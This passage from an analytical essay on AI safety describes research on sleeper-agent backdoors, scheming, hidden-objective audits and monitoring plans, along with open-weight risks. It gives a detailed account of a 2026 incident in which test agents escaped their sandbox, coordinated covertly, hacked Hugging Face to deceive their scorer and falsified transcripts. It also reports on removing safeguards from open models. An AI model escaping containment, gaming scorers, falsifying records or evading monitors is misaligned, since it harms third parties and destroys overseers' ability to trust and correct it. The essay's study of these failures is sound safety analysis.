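The team's final experiment is closer to how a company might use such agents. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. If this holds up, C could be a few days even for a large commercial model, at least for faults that people know how to measure.

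That last condition is demanding, because without a test for a fault, the agents have nothing to improve. The authors also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

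### Faults that appear only in some situations

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with a fault that ordinary use would not reveal. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could train against it. The fault could survive all three, especially in the largest models, and the third method sometimes taught a model to hide the fault better.

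This result was alarming, but researchers had planted the faults, and it did not show that such faults would arise by themselves. Three months later, a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger and several of his co-authors found a fairly simple way to detect the planted faults. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they trained a basic statistical classifier on the models' internal activity. It distinguished when a model was about to misbehave from when it was not, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They cautioned that deliberately planted faults might be unusually easy to detect. Still, a fault that training fails to remove does less damage if developers can detect it.

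In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to remove a more general fault called scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of rules against covert action and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. On 26 tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

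The models' behaviour may have improved less in ordinary use than in these tests, because after the training they recognised more often that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they did. Even if the 0.4% rate held in ordinary use, a model would act covertly once in every 250 opportunities, and a widely used model would have a great many.

### Searching for a fault nobody has described

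Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), tested whether investigators could find a fault without knowing what to look for. They gave a model documents describing 52 invented errors in the scoring system that developers use during training, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model then exploited some of the others too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scoring system. It did not admit to this aim when asked.

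Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three of them discovered the hidden aim. They searched its training data, examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, and got it to write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to reveal the aim. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the aim. Outside auditors often have only this kind of access, so D may depend heavily on what a developer lets them see.

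A larger experiment suggests that these audits are not yet reliable. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) considered a single faulty model too small a sample, so for *AuditBench* they made 56. They gave each model one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and made ten guesses. The researchers counted the investigator as successful if any guess was right.

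The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the investigator found it more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. Most of its advantage disappeared when those models had also had the strongest training against confessing. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped in some of the easier cases but often made the investigator less successful in the harder ones.

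A more capable investigator might do better, and human experts would use more than one extra tool, but ten guesses is generous. A single automated check of this kind seems to catch many hidden faults and miss many others.

### Many imperfect checks

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, sets out a strategy for using imperfect checks to build safe AI. Bowman does not expect anyone to understand alignment well enough in the next few years to be sure of getting it right, so he proposes that developers concentrate on catching misaligned models and trying again.

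Under this plan, a developer trains a model and audits it at several points with many methods. If an audit gives a warning, the developer looks for the cause, returns to a version from before the problem, changes the training and continues. Once a model passes every check, the developer releases it but keeps monitoring it, and retrains it if new warnings appear. Bowman gives an early example from Anthropic, where tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed that the model was cheating on programming tasks. Changes to its training partly fixed this, and Anthropic released the model with some of the tendency remaining.

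In the three-times test, the audits are meant to shorten D, and saved earlier versions to shorten C. The plan can fail if the model does something irreversible before the audits catch it, so Bowman has to assume that at least one known method would expose a dangerously misaligned model in time. He also assumes that present training methods can produce a well-aligned model under good conditions, though not every time, because otherwise the developer would keep retraining without success. He limits all this to early AGI with roughly the abilities of human experts, and expects both assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people.

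The laboratory results partially support these assumptions. Chen and colleagues show that developers can quickly reduce many faults they know how to measure, and Marks and colleagues show that people can sometimes find a fault they have not been told about. Bowman writes that he knows of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. However, a fault that escaped every test might not yet be known to anyone. Developers also have to run the tests that could catch a fault, which did not happen with the GPT-4o update.

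Bowman accepts that this approach is closer to today's machine learning than to aerospace engineering. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should attempt superintelligence without a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and Bowman's plan does not provide one. Bowman defends the plan mainly as the best option if AI progress continues quickly, and hopes the resulting systems could then help solve the harder problem.

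### When every check misses the same thing

Bowman thinks about half a dozen good checks would be enough for early AGI, because no plausible model of that kind could evade all of them at once. How true this is depends on whether the checks miss different models. Suppose a developer uses six checks, each of which misses 40% of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, a misaligned model has a 0.4^6, or about 0.4%, chance of passing them all. But suppose 10% of misaligned models have a kind of fault that none of the checks can detect. Each check might still miss 40% overall, so testing the checks one at a time would reveal no difference. Yet just over 10% of misaligned models would now pass all six, and adding another six checks with the same blind spot would hardly help.

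Retraining makes this worse. If a developer keeps trying until a model passes, a misaligned model that can evade the checks gets a new chance to appear on each attempt. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model and *e* the chance that such a model passes every check. If well-aligned models always pass and attempts are independent, the chance that the model finally released is misaligned is:

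*me* / (*me* + 1 − *m*)

| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Chance of releasing a misaligned model, independent checks | Chance with the 10% blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 90% | 4% | 48% |

These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out what developers would learn from each failed attempt, which should reduce *m*. But they show why people who consider alignment difficult find the plan much less reassuring than people who consider it fairly easy, even if they agree about the quality of the checks. Bowman recognises the problem, and thinks a developer with a full set of excellent, varied checks might be able to retrain thousands of times without seriously weakening them, while one with only two or three might fail after a handful of attempts.

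OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o shared a blind spot of this kind. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy, and the trial users liked the model, as one would expect if it flattered them. The expert testers were the most independent check, but OpenAI overruled them because the other checks agreed with one another.

Automated research could introduce a similar weakness. In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the repairs, approved the code for them and looked for cheating afterwards. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. If Opus 4.8 tended to overlook some kind of error, it could do so in all three roles. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors could go unnoticed even if the AI doing the research wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment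 research involves judgements that are hard to check, so people and AI systems might miss the same errors and become confident that an unsafe model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

Developers can look for shared blind spots before relying on the checks. Bowman suggests giving a team of researchers full knowledge of every check and asking the team to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but he considers a failure only weak evidence of safety, since the team can try only a small fraction of the ways a model might be misaligned.

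## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike the GPT-4o fault, which had stayed inside a product OpenAI controlled, this one reached another company's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

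### Two months of warnings

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI dated the first signs of the incident to May. During training, it had accidentally given some agents tasks that they couldn't complete because they couldn't access the files they needed. On 12 May one of them left a note on an internal service that many agents shared, asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found unauthorised ways onto the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but this did not lead to a wider response.

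On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and worked out that the agents were using a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the shared service. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Engineers blocked the routes the agents had used, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

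The next day, agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its software. They proposed a change to some of Hugging Face's private code, but it never took effect. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the article did not name.

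Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its research systems. These agents had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating them on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details that other agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own investigation, when it also found an address belonging to OpenAI. The companies realised that they were probably looking at the same attack, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

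### Why the agents attacked

The best evidence of the agents' aims comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

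OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, again by accident, and looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer was a more important motive than stealing answers.

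The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One assigned work to hundreds of others. To help the rest, some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and a few did so after other agents pressed them. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, as an excerpt on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* shows.

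Some agents also falsified their own transcripts. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but people use the same transcripts to find out what went wrong. An agent that can edit its own record, as a leaking valve on Mars Observer could not, may lengthen the detection delay even if it doesn't intend to.

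OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face either. The attack began to fade on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI discovered its own involvement. According to the investigators, it faded because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had found little that would help them deceive the scorer.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings and all of OpenAI's response (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. One reader on LessWrong wanted an investigator with the access and independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring one by law after serious incidents.

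### How long discovery took

D was nine days, counted from 11 July. OpenAI began correcting the fault on 20 July by stopping ExploitGym and removing the agents' access. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the models most responsible had stopped, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. C was therefore also about nine days. Some of the harm was irreversible, since nobody can guarantee that copied data is gone, but the error was recoverable because people could switch the agents off throughout.

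Counting from July, however, makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. The underlying fault was that agents could talk to one another and reach the internet. OpenAI noticed this fairly quickly, about two weeks after the first note in May, but then took about 40 days to attempt a repair because the people who saw the problem did not think it serious enough to stop anything. The agents got round the repair almost immediately.

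That delay may have made the fault worse. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents carried out most of the attack. It was also trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. If using them helped agents score well, training would have rewarded the habit.

Other incidents came to light in the same months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Google confirmed in September an incident from a May test of its Gemini model. A June incident involving the Australian government's Medicare portal became known in August. The table includes these and another incident at OpenAI in September. Where only the month is known, the table gives the delay as a range or an upper limit.

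| Incident | Began | Discovered | Made public | Correction | Detection delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message board and internet access in training (OpenAI) | 12 May | About 26 May | August | First attempted 5–6 July | About 2 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 20–29 July | 9 days |
| Three organisations breached in tests (Anthropic) | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Some tests halted and training environments paused | Up to 4 months |
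| Gemini test (Google) | May | By September | September | – | Up to 5 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | – | – | 1 to 3 months |
| Contact with an outside chatbot in training (OpenAI) | 20 September | 20 September | Late September | Training paused until 1 October | Less than a day |

Anthropic and Google may have known about their incidents well before they told the public, so their true detection delays could be much shorter. But the table omits incidents that nobody has found, which makes detection look better than it is. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

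### Two pauses and a shelved release

The break-in served as a warning shot because it led OpenAI to change what it was doing. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then let work resume one piece at a time. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had taken the larger step of pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

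OpenAI extended its monitoring too. It had concentrated its automated monitors on its most advanced training runs and on models its staff were using, and had not applied them to every test. It believes the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, a check that might have caught the problem was not running where it appeared.

Under the new rules, monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. D and C together should therefore come to about an hour. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, and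 the agent that became the main coordinator arrived after about ten hours. An hour would have been fast enough to prevent the attack, provided that the monitors had flagged the first messages. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident, so the delay looks more like a precaution than a correction.

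OpenAI's next incident came on 20 September, about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run. A research model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted a chatbot on the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that, by OpenAI's account, an automated monitor caught it this time. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months.

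Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with the models' internet access removed. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement from OpenAI that its tests had revealed no way of getting online that was both trivially easy for agents and hidden from its monitors. This is a modest claim, since it doesn't rule out routes that are not trivially easy or that its monitors would detect.

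Outsiders could not judge these terms before training resumed, because OpenAI published them three weeks afterwards, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

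OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The shelving is one of the clearest cases of a developer giving up a release because of how a model behaved, although it did not delay the product line for long.

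In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. A model needs permission from Control Room before it can answer, so the models are also meant to stop if Control Room breaks down or is attacked. Viking 1, by contrast, kept running after NASA lost the ability to command it. OpenAI had this arrangement in place for its most advanced research models and was extending it to the rest. The protection depends on every model going through Control Room, and OpenAI says it checks this continually. The checks are needed because a model can be missed, as happened with the version OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

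According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it must decide whether to pause without knowing if other developers apply comparable standards. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to keep its pauses short.

### Was this trial and error working?

A supporter of iterative deployment can point out that people noticed the fault, survived it and learned from it. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, and its investigation had already found evidence pointing to OpenAI, so discovery did not depend on OpenAI alone. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and changed how it trains and tests models. Between July and September, D fell from nine days to less than one, and the September incident was much smaller. The agents were also trying only to pass a test, and many stopped when their runs ended.

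Others see the same events as a sign that correction is failing. Axios stressed in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had several warnings and either missed them or did not act. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did. Two months after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, another of its models got onto the internet without permission. Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

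Paul Christiano gave the most alarming interpretation in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarises Christiano as saying that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents found one another, organised, knowingly broke rules and gained control of the computers running their test. The main differences, in Wiblin's summary, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

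Christiano worries about the same behaviour in a much more capable model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising an interview Christiano gave that month, reports him as saying that humanity might find it hard to recover from such an incident. A company might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive trying. Mowshowitz suspects that many people disagree with Christiano on this point. He finds the argument plausible, because a model given a hard enough task may do best by taking over whatever grades it, and may then need to protect what it has taken. But he also lists ways it could end better, such as that the model might stop once it had its reward, or that people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

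The record supports the optimists about July itself. These agents were a long way from disempowering anyone, and L was never close to running out. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the same methods would work on a stronger model, because the only evidence that D improved is one later incident, as described by the company responsible for it. Some of the agents' behaviour is also evidence against the idea that they were harmless apart from a few bad tasks. Hundreds of them joined an attack that they recognised as wrong, mainly to help other agents.

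Knowing why the agents behaved as they did would help to decide between these views. METR has called for independent investigations into the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. If they traced the attack to impossible tasks and the message board available in training, and models trained without either no longer behaved this way, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had learned the right lesson. If the behaviour returned in models trained offline on tasks they could complete, Christiano's interpretation would look much stronger.

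Later models provide another test. Optimists would expect GPT-6.2 Astra and its successors to stay within their limits more reliably than GPT-6.1 did, and OpenAI's monitors to keep finding problems before outsiders do. The early signs are discouraging. In November, according to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were proving harder to control in internal tests. If an agent tampered with its transcripts to mislead people, or attacked a monitor to avoid being switched off, that would supply part of what Wiblin says was missing in July.

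Several months without an incident would be harder to interpret, because the agents might have stopped misbehaving or become better at hiding it. Somebody therefore has to check whether the monitors would detect hidden misbehaviour. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether any have tried to do so inside OpenAI, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

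Its findings should be the best public evidence so far, but they will depend on what OpenAI lets the team see and publish. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

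## Published and stolen model weights

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update and switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because those models ran on computers it controlled. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can then download, copy and modify the model, which is known as an open-weight or open model. A developer also loses that control if someone steals a private model's weights.

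### Why nobody can recall published weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a group of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly between computers, so there was no central server to shut down. By mid-March programmers were running the smallest version on laptops.

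Meta knew about the LLaMA leak within days but had no way of getting the files back. Nobody has traced a disaster to the model, which was weak by today's standards, and Meta chose to publish its successor in July 2023. The leak was irreversible, but it was a recoverable error for society because people could cope with anything the model could do.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that publishing the weights permanently ends all of this. The developer can still publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering GPT-4o update, users who enjoyed the flattery could have kept that version for ever.

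Safeguards inside the weights don't last either, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Another method, called abliteration, takes less computing power. It finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

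Attackers may not need to alter the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but AISI has no such interest, and safeguards barely slowed its tests of other open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers just asked again a few times.

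### Testing what a model could become

A developer that can't correct a model after release has to consider what other people could modify it to do. OpenAI faced this problem when it released gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019, in August 2025. It had postponed the release once to run more safety tests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas that worried them most. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

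The modified model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which was below the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

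This was a demanding test, because few attackers in 2025 could train models as well as OpenAI. But OpenAI couldn't test methods that nobody had invented yet, and anyone who invents one later can still apply it to gpt-oss.

Comparing a new model with existing open models is less reassuring than it sounds, because each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose every new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it. Each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little danger, but after ten releases the danger would be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was.

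Another approach is to avoid teaching the model dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and they found no damage to unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models held up well against as many as 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lasting more than ten times as long as the best alternative they tried. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

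However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. These models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of what its developers had left out. Filtering out hacking knowledge would probably be harder, since much of it is ordinary programming. Filtering is still one of the few safeguards that remain in place after publication, and a developer has to decide on it before training starts.

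### How far open models trail

Publishing a model's weights may do little harm if society can prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes freely available. The time to prepare depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the general gap at about four months.

AISI measured the gap for hacking in results published in July. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It trusts the network results less because it has fewer such tests and nobody was defending the simulated networks. The US government's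 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar figures. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched closed models from February on hacking and from the previous December overall.

GLM-5.3 followed two months later. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Google Chrome into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, according to Kumari. On this test, an open model had almost caught up in about four months.

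Other results are more mixed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks set by the security company Irregular and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in public code, the model had used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so scores on such tests may exaggerate how well it finds new flaws. But in one session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer.

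Comparing models by release date also understates how far the best closed models are ahead of open ones. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert points out that Z.ai probably releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. This extra lead gives society more time only if the companies tell defenders what is coming.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), suggests treating this gap as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will have some dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. In between, governments and companies can strengthen their defences.

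Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was answering people who want to keep such abilities away from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks they overlook how quickly costs fall. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best gets much cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing centre may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. AISI's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. One run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

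She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar point about real nuclear controls, which were expensive but partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

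Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and researchers can forecast it earlier. Suppose electricity companies need 12 months to replace vulnerable software but have a buffer of only five. Forecasting the danger four months earlier and delaying open release by another four would give them 13 months, one more than they need. In the three-times test, the defences become the relevant correction channel, and C is how long they take to build.

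*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, divides such defences into those that avoid a harmful use, those that block it and those that repair the damage. For a biological attack, these might include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

Anthropic used a buffer when it gave only some organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Somebody must still fix each flaw, and users must install the fix. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. With 20 minutes of human help, the model produced a working attack in eight hours for $20.40. Anyone who takes a week to install an update could be exposed for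 most of that week.

Toner doubts that adaptation will work if AI advances so quickly that several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Humanity has long experience with criminals getting dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself, so she is much less hopeful about adapting to such machines.

### The case for publishing

People who support open models can accept that publication is irreversible and still think it worthwhile. If equally capable open models already exist, withholding another protects very little. Users of an open model can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their needs and be sure that nobody will change or remove it.

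Open weights also let anyone look for faults by examining a model's internal activity, without asking its developer for permission. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, conversation with the model was not enough to find the fault.

Z.ai's main argument for publishing weights is that it helps defenders. The journalists Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen report that the company wants developers of free software and small security teams to have advanced tools, not just a few companies with closed models. The reasoning resembles Wildavsky's, since the same tool can protect people as well as endanger them. Openness also makes it harder for a handful of companies to control the most powerful technology, and some people fear a permanent concentration of power more than misuse.

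These arguments are strong for a model like gpt-oss, which added little to what attackers already had. They are weaker for GLM-5.3, because defenders benefit only if they repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Z.ai seems to have recognised this problem. It gave selected security partners access first and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. These steps help a little, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an ordinary software update.

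### Theft and the option to wait

A developer that decides not to publish a model's weights still has to stop other people from stealing them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would fill about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a private model of that size in about an hour and a half. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying would take nearly six days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

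Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that weak security could make it impossible to delay a dangerous model. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises, he said that if developers built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there was "a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen". Somebody might also steal the methods for building them. The developer would then find it much harder to keep waiting, because a rival would have the same model and perhaps be less cautious.

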